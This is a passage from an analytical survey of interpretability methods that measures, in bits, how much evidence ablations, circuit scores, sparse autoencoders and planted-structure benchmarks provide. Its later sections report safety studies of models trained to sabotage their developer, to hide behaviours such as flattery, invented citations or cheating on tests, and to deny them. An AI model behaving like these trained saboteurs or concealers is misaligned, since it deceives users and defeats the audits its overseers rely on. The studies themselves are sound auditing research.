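If each of Yavuz's 4,096 runs gave an independent yes-or-no answer with even odds, the suite would provide 4,096 bits. But most of the answers were predictable. On the capital-city questions, a researcher who had measured the clean model and the 12 single ablations could have added up the effects and predicted the other 4,083 results, leaving about 1% of the variation unexplained. The prediction reduces the typical spread of each result to a tenth of its original size, so about 3.3 bits of every result were already known. On the two-step questions, where the additive fit explains 84% to 90% of the variation, it is 1.3 to 1.7 bits. (These figures are calculated from the published fits and assume bell-shaped errors.)

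The limit is firmer for flips. If effects add up exactly, 12 numbers and a threshold determine which subsets flip the answer. A standard result in geometry then limits the possible patterns of flips to at most about $2^{116}$, so all 4,096 yes-or-no results together provide at most about 116 bits. The real figure is probably much lower, since many of those patterns require effects of very unlikely sizes.

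We can't know in advance that the effects will be additive, so it's worth testing, but the test doesn't require 4,096 runs. Ablating the full group shows whether the individual effects add up to the group's effect, though positive and negative interactions could cancel. Testing all 66 pairs as well would show every pairwise interaction and bring the total to 80 runs, including the clean one. Yavuz found no pairwise interactions on the capital-city questions and between 4 and 11 per model among about 700 pairs on the two-step questions.

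The complete suite was still a sensible choice, because small models take almost no compute to run and the suite settles questions such as whether any separate subsets exist. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also tests every subset, for groups of seven to nine neurons involved in tasks such as plural endings. But the number of subsets doubles with each added component. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

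### Choosing ablations on which explanations disagree

Two older statistical methods help researchers find ablations that distinguish between the remaining explanations, even without a complete list of those explanations. Unless noted otherwise, the numbers in this part are our own calculations and assume error-free results.

Group testing is useful when only a few components matter. Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 to screen army recruits for syphilis by mixing their blood samples. One negative test on a mixed sample would clear everyone in the group. Similarly, an ablation experiment can remove a group of heads at once and clear all of them if nothing changes.

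Testing heads in groups could reduce the number of tests needed to find the eight backup name movers. Identifying 8 heads among 141 takes about 42 bits. Testing one head at a time with the name movers removed gives only 0.31 bits per test on average, because most heads are not backups. A random group of 12 has about an even chance of containing at least one backup, so testing the group gives almost one bit. In principle, a little over 42 group tests could therefore replace 141 single ones, though practical schemes need more.

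This calculation assumes that ablating a group changes the behaviour whenever the group contains a backup. This can fail because of self-repair, where the remaining backups compensate for the missing one. Heads that push against the answer can also cancel the effect of heads that support it. An easy warning sign to check for is that ablating a group changes the answer but ablating either half alone doesn't. The two halves then contain substitutes for each other, or small effects that only matter together.

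Factorial design is better when many components each contribute a little, as on the two-step questions. Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1920s for crop trials, in which he varied several treatments at once. For ablations, each run removes about half the components in a planned combination. The researcher then estimates a component's effect by comparing all the runs that include it with all the runs that don't. For 12 neurons, the options are:

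| Design | Runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron at a time | 13 | Each neuron's effect when all the others are intact |
| Smallest balanced factorial | 16 | Each neuron's average effect, if no two neurons interact |
| Larger fraction | 32 | Each neuron's average effect, even if pairs interact |
| Larger fraction | 256 | Also every pairwise interaction |
| Every subset | 4,096 | Every interaction, up to all 12 neurons at once |

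(The 32-run and 256-run designs assume that interactions among three or more neurons are negligible.)

When measurements are noisy, the 16-run design estimates each effect with an eighth of the variance of the 13-run design, because every run contributes to every estimate. Noise can matter even in a network that always gives the same output for a given input. In the two-step study, for example, Yavuz used low-precision arithmetic, and rounding changed some results by up to half a logit.

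A factorial design can also reveal backups. If either A or B is sufficient for a behaviour measured at 2 units, removing either one alone has no effect. But removing A reduces the behaviour by 2 units in the runs where B is missing, so A's average effect across the design is 1 unit.

Neither method helps if every run uses the wrong kind of ablation, as happened when the neurons were zeroed for the capital-city questions. Removing half of a model's heads would also usually destroy the behaviour completely, whichever half it was, so the run would provide no information.

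### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

Even an ablation that removes less than half the model can give no information if the score isn't sensitive to its effects. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each head of GPT-2 small on two tasks. The model copied the fourth word of a list that the prompt had started to repeat with 99.5% accuracy, but it never got simple addition right. Accuracy on addition therefore couldn't fall, and on copying, ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the right answer, which could still change on both tasks.

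Huang had also found a mistake in an existing ablation program. In GPT-2, each head produces its own output, and the layer then mixes all 12 outputs before adding them to the residual stream. The program zeroed a slice of the numbers after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's output instead of the whole output of one head. Its results had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. A suite of 144 ablations with this mistake provides almost no information about individual heads, even though each result looks normal.

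With the correct method, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of the five lowered the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads and 5% for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets matched the chosen five, so p was 0.001, which allows at most 10 bits of evidence.

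Those bits support a limited claim. The ranking of heads was nearly identical on the two sets of prompts, so the top five would almost certainly beat random heads whether they copy words or do something every task needs. Huang also calculated the effects of the 1,000 random sets by averaging effects from the 144 single ablations, and never removed five heads together, so the study can't detect self-repair.

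Comparing the tasks is more informative about what the heads do. Ablating the same heads lowered the log-probability on addition about two thirds as much as on copying (calculated from the reported difference). The difference between the tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads, with p = 0.078, or at most 3.7 bits of evidence. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts, p rose to 0.274, or at most 1.9 bits. The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is little evidence that they are specialized for it.

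Matched controls can reverse a conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks 324 heads in a gene-activity model by how well their attention matched known relationships between genes. Ablating 20 random heads did slightly more damage than ablating the top-ranked ones. Without this comparison, the researchers might have attributed the missing effect of ablating the top-ranked heads to self-repair, but it now seems more likely that the ranking picked out the wrong heads.

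### Predicting an intervention before running it

If researchers understand what a component does, they should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, includes a test of this. The team asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that seemed to represent "green". They were active on similar text and promoted similar words. But turning down one changed the answer to "Red", while turning down the other had no effect.

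The two features affected different later features, although they had looked interchangeable. The one that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages, so the team expected it to matter for a question about those codes. When they asked for the code for green and turned this feature down, the model gave the code for blue.

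To see how general this was, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with one feature in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the correct one from 0 for first to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the text that activates each feature most, the average was 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes lowered it to 0.446, and also adding the connections to later features lowered it to 0.355.

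The usual descriptions of features therefore contained almost no information about which one would change the answer. With four equally likely candidates, identifying the right one takes 2 bits. If the chance of each position falls off smoothly from first to last, an average of 0.457 corresponds to about 0.01 bits and 0.355 to about 0.11 bits. (This conversion is calculated here. The real figures could be higher if Opus tended to rank the right feature either first or last.)

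Ten groups are also too few to be sure that Opus did better than guessing. Opus ranked each group several times with the features in different orders, but repeated rankings of the same features aren't independent tests. If it had given each group one random ranking and repeated it every time, it would have scored 0.355 or better about one time in ten.

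## Testing methods on models whose structure is known in advance

Anthropic's team could score Opus's rankings because it had already used interventions to find which feature changed each answer. Researchers who study a language model usually have no known answers to compare against. They can measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, but they can't check directly whether it is the right circuit. One way around this is to build or train a model whose structure they know, then test whether a method, or people who haven't been told the structure, can find it.

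Researchers can estimate the likelihood ratio of a method's report by counting how often the method reports a mechanism in models where it was planted and in models without it. Suppose it does so in 80 of 100 models with the mechanism and 10 of 100 without it. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 8, or 3 bits of evidence for the mechanism, and the absence of a report is 2.2 bits against it. If one model in 100 has the mechanism, a report on a model whose structure is unknown raises the probability that it has the mechanism from 1% to about 7.5%. This assumes that the method's error rates are the same on the new model as on the test models.

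Such a test also needs clean models, because models with planted flaws show only how often a method misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models at Anthropic. They identified all three that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. With so few models, at the 95% confidence level, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37% and the false alarm rate as high as 78%. If we estimate the rates by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, a flag provides about 1.7 bits of evidence that a model is a saboteur. (Both calculations are our own.) The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the audit would catch models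 that did.

### Knowing the task but not the mechanism

Researchers can choose what a network learns to compute without knowing how the network computes it. In a SERI MATS research sprint under John Wentworth, one team tried to define what it means for two networks to do the same thing internally. It trained 20 networks to return the first bit of a five-bit sequence, and 20 more to return a random but fixed bit for each sequence. The team reasoned that there are many ways to copy a bit, while almost the only way to compute a random function is to memorise a table, so it expected the networks trained on the random function to resemble each other more.

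To measure the resemblance between a layer $X$ of one network and a layer $Y$ of another, the team divided their mutual information by the total information in both:

$$\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)+H(Y)-I(X;Y)}$$

The ratio is 1 if the activations of each layer determine those of the other. In their final layers, the random-function networks shared slightly more information at the low end, a difference in the predicted direction. But the graphs were messy, and the team found it very hard to tell whether they supported the prediction. It concluded that the results were some evidence against its theory, and probably stronger evidence that it had chosen the wrong experiment.

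The team had no pair of networks that it knew to work differently inside, so it couldn't check whether the measure would detect the difference. The only comparison with a known answer was between a network and itself, and the averaged score fell short of its maximum there. The measure also had little room to vary. Five-bit sequences have 32 possible values, so a layer can carry at most 5 bits about the input, and a layer of continuous activations will often carry all 5. The result then depends heavily on how close two activations must be to count as equal, and the team hadn't worked out the effect of that setting.

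### Circuits written into the weights

The most direct way to plant a mechanism is to write it. Tracr, a tool released in 2023, compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that GPT-2 small is. Every step of the computation is then known, but the weights come from a compiler and not from training. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, is a compromise. Its small transformers do go through training, under a constraint that makes them compute their answers through a specified circuit. (The AlgZoo networks are also small, but they learned their structure and nobody planted it.)

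Even when researchers plant a circuit in a model, they may have to work out which edges belong to it before they can use it to grade a method. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare InterpBench's circuits with the output of methods that search for edges. InterpBench specifies which components belong to each circuit, but the edges it lists between them can leave out signals that the components send. For one task, the list had 30 edges, but the researchers needed 587 to reproduce the circuit's behaviour exactly. They excluded another task because they couldn't get the two versions of its circuit to agree. A method that returned only the 30 listed edges would get a perfect score against the list but miss 95% of the larger set.

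The ten planted circuits they kept account for nearly all of the models' behaviour. With resampling ablation everywhere outside the circuit, each circuit gave the full model's answer between 97.3% and 100% of the time. Published circuits from pretrained models match the full model less reliably. The circuit for GPT-2 small's name-choosing task reached 99%, but a 24-edge circuit for completing Python documentation in a four-layer model reached only 34%.

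### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers often choose between circuits by their faithfulness. Geng and colleagues tested whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduces the model's behaviour. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, as the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. For behaviour, they used 100 other prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, except that in the later-year task they counted any later year. The behaviour test always used resampling ablation outside the circuit. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would have an advantage.

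Four published discovery methods supplied the circuits, each with 30 random seeds per task. The rates below are for four tasks in pretrained language models, so no planting was involved:

| Discovery method | Worse circuit scored higher, resampling | Bits per pair | Worse circuit scored higher, zero ablation | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 0.44 | 42.9% | 0.01 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 0.37 | 44.1% | 0.01 |
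| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.27 | 39.9% | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 0.20 | 37.6% | 0.04 |

We calculated the bits ourselves, assuming that either circuit was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, that the score is wrong equally often whichever circuit is better, and that the researcher learns only which circuit scored higher. The gain is then 1 bit minus the entropy of the error, as with the 4–4 test that sometimes errs. The resampling figures are upper estimates because the published rates include tied pairs in the denominator, which counts them as correct choices.

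We also can't add up the bits from different pairs. Thirty circuits form 435 pairs, which at 0.44 bits each would come to 190 bits, but specifying the order of 30 circuits takes only 108 bits.

Although reversals were common under resampling, in half of them the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did at most 0.67 percentage points worse on the behaviour test. That is about two answers in 300, which could easily be noise. Only 36 of the 5,316 pairs (0.7%) were reversals of five points or more, compared with 9.5% of pairs under zero ablation. A researcher who picks circuits by their score under resampling will therefore often pick the worse of two good circuits, but will seldom pick a bad one.

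Zero ablation distorted comparisons much more in another experiment, where Geng and colleagues made the circuits themselves instead of using a discovery method. They took the published 235-edge circuit for GPT-2 small's later-year task and replaced anywhere from one edge to three quarters of the edges, which gave 180 circuits and 16,110 pairs. Under resampling, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs. Under zero ablation it did so in 53.4%, and was worse by 25.5 points on average. On the same assumptions as before, a comparison with that error rate gives 0.003 bits, barely more than a coin toss would.

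The failure is easier to see in models with planted circuits, because the right circuit is among the candidates. On one InterpBench task, 129 of 180 altered circuits scored higher under zero ablation than the planted circuit they came from. On average, those 129 reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the planted circuit did.

A score that is wrong 70% of the time still gives about 0.12 bits of information per pair to a researcher who knows to reverse it. The researcher could in principle learn to do this by calibrating the score on planted models. But the error rate under zero ablation ranged from 8% to 70% across the ten planted tasks, so a researcher with a new model wouldn't know whether to trust the score or reverse it.

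### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components don't compute what they do in the intact model. One circuit may be less affected by the changed inputs than another, and score higher for that reason alone.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs in which the worse circuit scored higher on both sets of prompts and was worse by at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, and counted the pair as repaired if a single selection made the better circuit score higher on both sets of prompts. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from pretrained models and 47 of the 50 from planted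 ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, which typically meant the inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can decide which circuit scores higher, but weaker evidence that the intact signals are special. If each of the 50 attempts per pair had an independent one-in-ten chance of putting the circuits in the right order, at least one would succeed for more than 99% of pairs, though real attempts on the same pair aren't independent. Running the same search on pairs that were already in the right order, or restoring signals from an unrelated prompt, would show how much of the 96% comes from trying many times. Geng and colleagues point out that restoring signals isn't a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed.

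Their behaviour test has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it also replaces everything outside the circuit. A circuit can also give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism. The reversals therefore show that two measures of a circuit's output disagree, and only the planted models provide independent knowledge of the mechanism.

Faithfulness scores ranked circuits more accurately on planted models than on pretrained ones. Across all four discovery methods, the worse circuit scored higher in 8.7% of planted pairs and 18.0% of pretrained pairs under resampling, and in 28.9% and 41.2% under zero ablation. Geng and colleagues don't attribute the difference to planting alone, because the tasks and circuits also differed. Part of the difference seems to come from ties, since on seven of the ten planted tasks the circuits that EAP-IG found gave the full model's answer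 every time, so there was no worse circuit to choose. Someone who calibrated faithfulness on InterpBench alone would underestimate the error rate on pretrained models, by about half under resampling.

### Synthetic activations

Researchers can plant known structure without a network by testing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations built as sums of known directions. Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on real activations, also ran this kind of test. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each synthetic activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE and configured each with the number of true features and the number to expect in each activation.

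In the simpler version, every feature was active equally often, in one sample out of 160. An SAE type called TopK, which allows the same number of active features in every sample, recovered 99.9% of the true features. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

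In real models, some features are active far more often than others. The second version imitated this with frequencies that ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000:

| SAE type | True features recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 43% | 71% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | 7–9% | 71% |

All four types of SAE explained the same share of the variance, so explained variance gives about zero bits of evidence about whether an SAE recovered 43% of the features or 8%. Researchers could discover this only because they had planted the features themselves. On real activations they can measure explained variance, but they can't check how many features an SAE recovered because they don't know the true ones.

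The 7–9% figure understates how much of the network's usual activity the SAEs captured, because the features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent. If they were exactly the most frequent 7–9%, they would account for 50% to 59% of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%, by our own calculation from the distribution of frequencies. An SAE could therefore describe much of what usually happens in a network and still miss most of its features. Whether that matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to know if a model is about to do something it seldom does will care mostly about rare features.

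The synthetic data fitted the theory behind SAEs closely, since every activation was a sparse sum of fixed directions. The features were also independent, unlike real concepts, and each SAE had the right dictionary size. It is hard to see why the three weaker types would do better on messier data whose true features nobody knows, although real features might be arranged in a way that helps. We can conclude less from TopK's success, because it depended on settings that suited it. In the simpler version, the SAE had exactly the right number of features built in, which a researcher with a real model has to guess.

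### Models trained to keep a secret

In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour or objective, and others try to find out what it is. In the game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models that rate a language model's answers in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, which makes it difficult to compare tools using human teams.

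AI agents can repeat an auditing exercise as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent had uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. But with only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with chat transcripts that demonstrate it and with synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It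 finished by listing ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate | Expected gain, out of 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 1.4 |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% | 2.9 |
| Making the model write the user's side of the chat, with the same help | 53.2% | 2.5 |
| Putting words in the model's mouth, with the same help | 51.6% | 2.4 |
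| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% | 0.7 |

We calculated the last column ourselves, assuming that 1,000 behaviours were equally likely beforehand and that when a list of ten guesses omits the true behaviour, the reader learns only that it is one of the other 990. Under these assumptions, even the best tool provides less than a third of the information needed to identify the behaviour, partly because the reader still has to choose among ten guesses.

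The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that read or change its internals had mixed results. On models trained with documents and the milder method, they raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average. On models trained with the stricter method, they lowered it by about 4 points. On one model, SAE features about AI governance led the investigator to a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them, but two of the text-based tools found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

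Part of the problem is how the investigator uses the tools. On a model that secretly cheats on programming tests, the SAE returned relevant features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs where it could use raw text completion without a helper, it never tried it. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it, and a more capable agent might get more from the same activations.

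AuditBench also counts hits but not false alarms. The investigator has to produce ten guesses whatever it finds, so it would produce ten even for a model with no hidden behavior. We can use the success rates to compare tools, but they don't give a likelihood ratio for the claim that a model has a hidden behavior.

A test model may also show little or none of its documented behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the one in the main results. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. The researchers registered both criteria in advance. Seven of the 13 models passed, and the researchers' own detection method worked on all seven. For the other six,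 a failed audit is ambiguous, because the tool may have missed the behaviour or there may have been very little to find.

### Does planted structure resemble what training produces?

The main objection to all of these tests is that planted structure may differ from the structure models learn on their own. Researchers usually plant a quirk by briefly training a finished model on data about one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small, easily read part of the model's activations. An ordinary model develops its habits gradually, along with everything else it learns.

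Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects attempts to find it. They gave each small language model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until nearly all the versions showed it about equally often. Then they tried to find the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

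If only the behaviour mattered, the oracles should have done equally well on every version. Instead, their success depended heavily on how the quirk had got there:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Oracle success rate | Evidence from finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training, average of the methods | 41.1% | 0.76 bits |
| Changes to part of the model's original training data | 10.8% | 0.16 bits |
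| Learning from the outputs of a model with the quirk | 16.3% | 0.26 bits |
| The same, when that model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% | 0.08 bits |

The last column, which we also calculated ourselves, shows how this affects calibration. If the oracle never reports a quirk that isn't there, a clean result gives $\log_2\frac{1}{1-s}$ bits of evidence that the model has no quirk, where $s$ is the oracle's success rate on models that have one. An auditor who had calibrated the oracle on directly trained models would overstate this evidence about fivefold if any quirk would in fact have come from the original training data.

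The method in the second row is probably the most realistic, since it adds the quirk during a normal stage of training along with much other data. The models it produces are also among the hardest to interpret. The other methods had no consistent ranking. Mixing unrelated data into the training, which earlier work had recommended for realism, lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data hardly mattered, so the differences aren't just due to chance. The models had only about a billion weights, and Szablewski and colleagues could not test quirks that come from earlier stages of training, which they expect to be even harder to find.

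Planted structure may not always be easier to find than natural structure, so a method that fails to find it can't necessarily be ruled out. Narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models with the same quirk, each showing it 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they would produce at the end, turned up words related to the quirk more often in the model that answered normally.

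Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed more about a model's quirk the better the model had kept its general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This is only a correlation, and the models also differed in how they had been trained. Still, a method can fail because planting the quirk damaged the model, and Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest checking for such damage before blaming the method. To repair it, they average the trained weights with the original ones, which weakens the quirk somewhat but restores much of the model's normal behaviour.

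Trying the same tools on behaviour that nobody planted is a more direct test of whether planted results transfer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look through a model's responses for anything unexpected and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short program and answered that a function given the inputs 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

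Experiments like this provide known correct answers without anyone having to plant something in the model, at least for questions about behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used this approach to test activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, all of which had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and with predictors from two other companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not change it.

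Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier to detect than natural behaviours are to explain because a planted quirk tends to appear in the activations as something out of place. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, so the investigator learns nothing new by finding it in the activations. The investigator still lacks the link between cause and behaviour, and the language tool's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that actually changed the behaviour.

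The results differ from those of the auditing games partly because the tasks differ. A tool could be good at naming a hidden quirk and poor at predicting the effect of an edit, even if planted and natural behaviours looked the same inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude ablation and patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model would in effect be running the experiment it was supposed to predict, so their result doesn't apply to the methods that circuit research relies on most. For the three tools they did test, success on planted quirks is weak evidence that the same tool will explain an ordinary mistake.

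## Revising assumptions by trial and error, or choosing experiments for their information

Researchers usually assume something about how a network stores information, build a tool on that assumption and check a few summary scores. When the tool does poorly, as the activation tools did on ordinary mistakes, they adjust it and try again. In Bayesian experimental design, researchers first list rival explanations and what each one predicts, then run the experiment they expect to distinguish best between them.

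### Five versions of the sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are a good example of the loop because researchers have revised them many times since 2023. Every version approximates a set of activations $x$ as a sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. There are many more features than activations, so there are endless ways to write such a sum. The SAE therefore needs a rule that keeps most features at zero, and the versions differ mainly in this rule:

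| Version | How it limits the active features | What it assumes about features |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Training adds a cost proportional to the total strength of the active features | Total strength is a good stand-in for the number of active features |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ strongest features for each token | Every token involves the same number of features |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature and sets weaker values to zero | Each feature has a natural cut-off between on and off |
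| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest values across a whole batch of tokens, $k$ per token on average | Some tokens involve more features than others |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries, in which the first part must also work without the rest | Some features are more general than others |

Each revision addresses a fault in an earlier version. The L1 penalty makes active features weaker than they should be, because it penalizes their strength as well as their number. TopK drops the penalty and fixes the number of active features per token, so a full stop gets as many as a word with several meanings. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number vary. Matryoshka SAEs address a problem called absorption, in which a general feature stays off for some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may stay off for "snake"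 because the "snake" feature already includes that information.

Researchers found absorption by comparing individual features with probes for a word's first letter. The summary scores alone would not have revealed it. Trial and error is therefore guided by evidence, and researchers learn more from it when they look beyond the scores.

But all five versions keep the assumption that activations are sums of fixed directions. A bad score seldom threatens this assumption, since the dictionary might just be too small or the penalty too strong. Suppose that a redesign raises the score 95% of the time if the assumption is true and 85% of the time if it is false. Each improvement then gives 0.16 bits of evidence for the assumption. Four improvements in a row, enough to get from the first version to the fifth, would raise a 50% credence to only 61%. (The probabilities are invented, and the calculation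 treats the four improvements as independent.)

### What a few scores can teach

Testing an SAE with 24,576 features on 10,000 tokens produces about 246 million feature values. Researchers often reduce these to a handful of scores, such as explained variance and the average number of active features. If we calculate a score $S$ from the full result $R$ alone, the data-processing inequality says that for any question $\theta$,

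$$I(\theta;S) \le I(\theta;R).$$

A score can't contain more information about the question than the full result did, and it usually contains far less. Two scores that can each distinguish 30 levels together provide at most 9.8 bits about any question. A researcher who only checks whether the main score went up learns at most 1 bit per round on average. People may still find a short summary easier to use than the full table, but only if it keeps the information relevant to their question.

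Explained variance may not show which design recovers the most true features. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, TopK recovered several times as many as three later designs, although all four had the same explained variance.

Circuit scores can have the same weakness even when measured very precisely. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calculated better error bars for activation patching on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small. Patching in three name movers restored 96.4% of the normal preference for the right name, and patching in a circuit of 13 heads restored 97.2%. With 2,000 samples, the margin of error was about half a percentage point, so the score barely separates the two circuits, probably because the name movers' activations already contain the earlier heads' results. The score is good evidence that the name movers matter but gives almost no information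 about whether the other ten heads belong in the circuit.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate between researchers, one participant objects to judging explanations by how much of a model's performance they recover. On a scale that starts from an ablated model, GPT-2 small already gets most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2 small. The participant roughly estimates that an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance is only as good as GPT-3.5. The other side replies that the important differences may be concentrated in a few places, which a researcher could study directly without explaining 98% of the model's performance.

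### Picking the best of many variants

Trying many variants and reporting the best one makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Let $p$ be the chance that a useless variant reaches some impressive score by luck. If a useful variant would certainly reach it, then a single variant tested once gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of evidence that it is useful. With $N$ variants, the chance that at least one useless variant reaches the score is at most $Np$, so the evidence from the best one is at least

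$$\log_2\frac{1}{Np} = \log_2\frac{1}{p} - \log_2 N.$$

Selecting the best of $N$ variants can therefore create up to $\log_2 N$ bits of apparent evidence. Suppose 20 variants each have a 5% chance of a lucky score. If the best variant's score is lucky, it seems to provide 4.3 bits. But if the variants are independent, the chance of at least one lucky score is 64%, so it provides only 0.64 bits. Someone who ran all 15,840 of Mahale's analyses and published only the most favourable could create up to 14 bits of apparent evidence.

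The simplest correction that Asiaee recommends is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates and an overall error rate of 5%, each candidate's interval may be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Using the standard formula for a fixed number of runs, we calculated that keeping the intervals equally narrow requires only about 1.8 times as many runs per candidate, or 2.9 times as many with 1,000 candidates. Researchers can also test only the top candidates on new prompts, as Huang did with the five attention heads that had the largest effects.

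Correcting for the number of variants tried works only if researchers count all of them, including those they abandoned after a glance at the results. Testing the winning variant on new prompts removes the effect of luck, but if the score measures the wrong thing, that variant will do well on the new prompts too.

### The case for fast loops

An experiment that provides few bits may still be a good use of time. If each round of a loop takes ten minutes and provides 0.05 bits of new information, the researcher gains 0.3 bits per hour. A careful experiment that provides 1.5 bits but takes two eight-hour days yields only about 0.09 bits per hour. This difference in speed is realistic for interpretability, where many ablations take seconds. *HESP* (2026), a method for AI agents that look for the causes of alerts, similarly ranks each possible test by its expected information gain divided by its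 cost.

If rival explanations all predict the same scores, a trial-and-error loop gives zero bits of information about which is right, however fast it runs. A researcher comparing approaches by information gained per hour therefore still has to work out what each explanation predicts.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching and mentors new interpretability researchers, advises newcomers to maximise the information they gain per unit of time while exploring, and says they don't need a plan as long as they are learning. He suggests they start with projects of one to five days, then do sprints of one or two weeks, changing projects after each sprint unless it went very well. Once they have a hypothesis to test, he tells them to treat every result as false until proven otherwise, especially the exciting ones. His advice supports using fast loops to find ideas, but not treating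 a loop's best score as confirmation.

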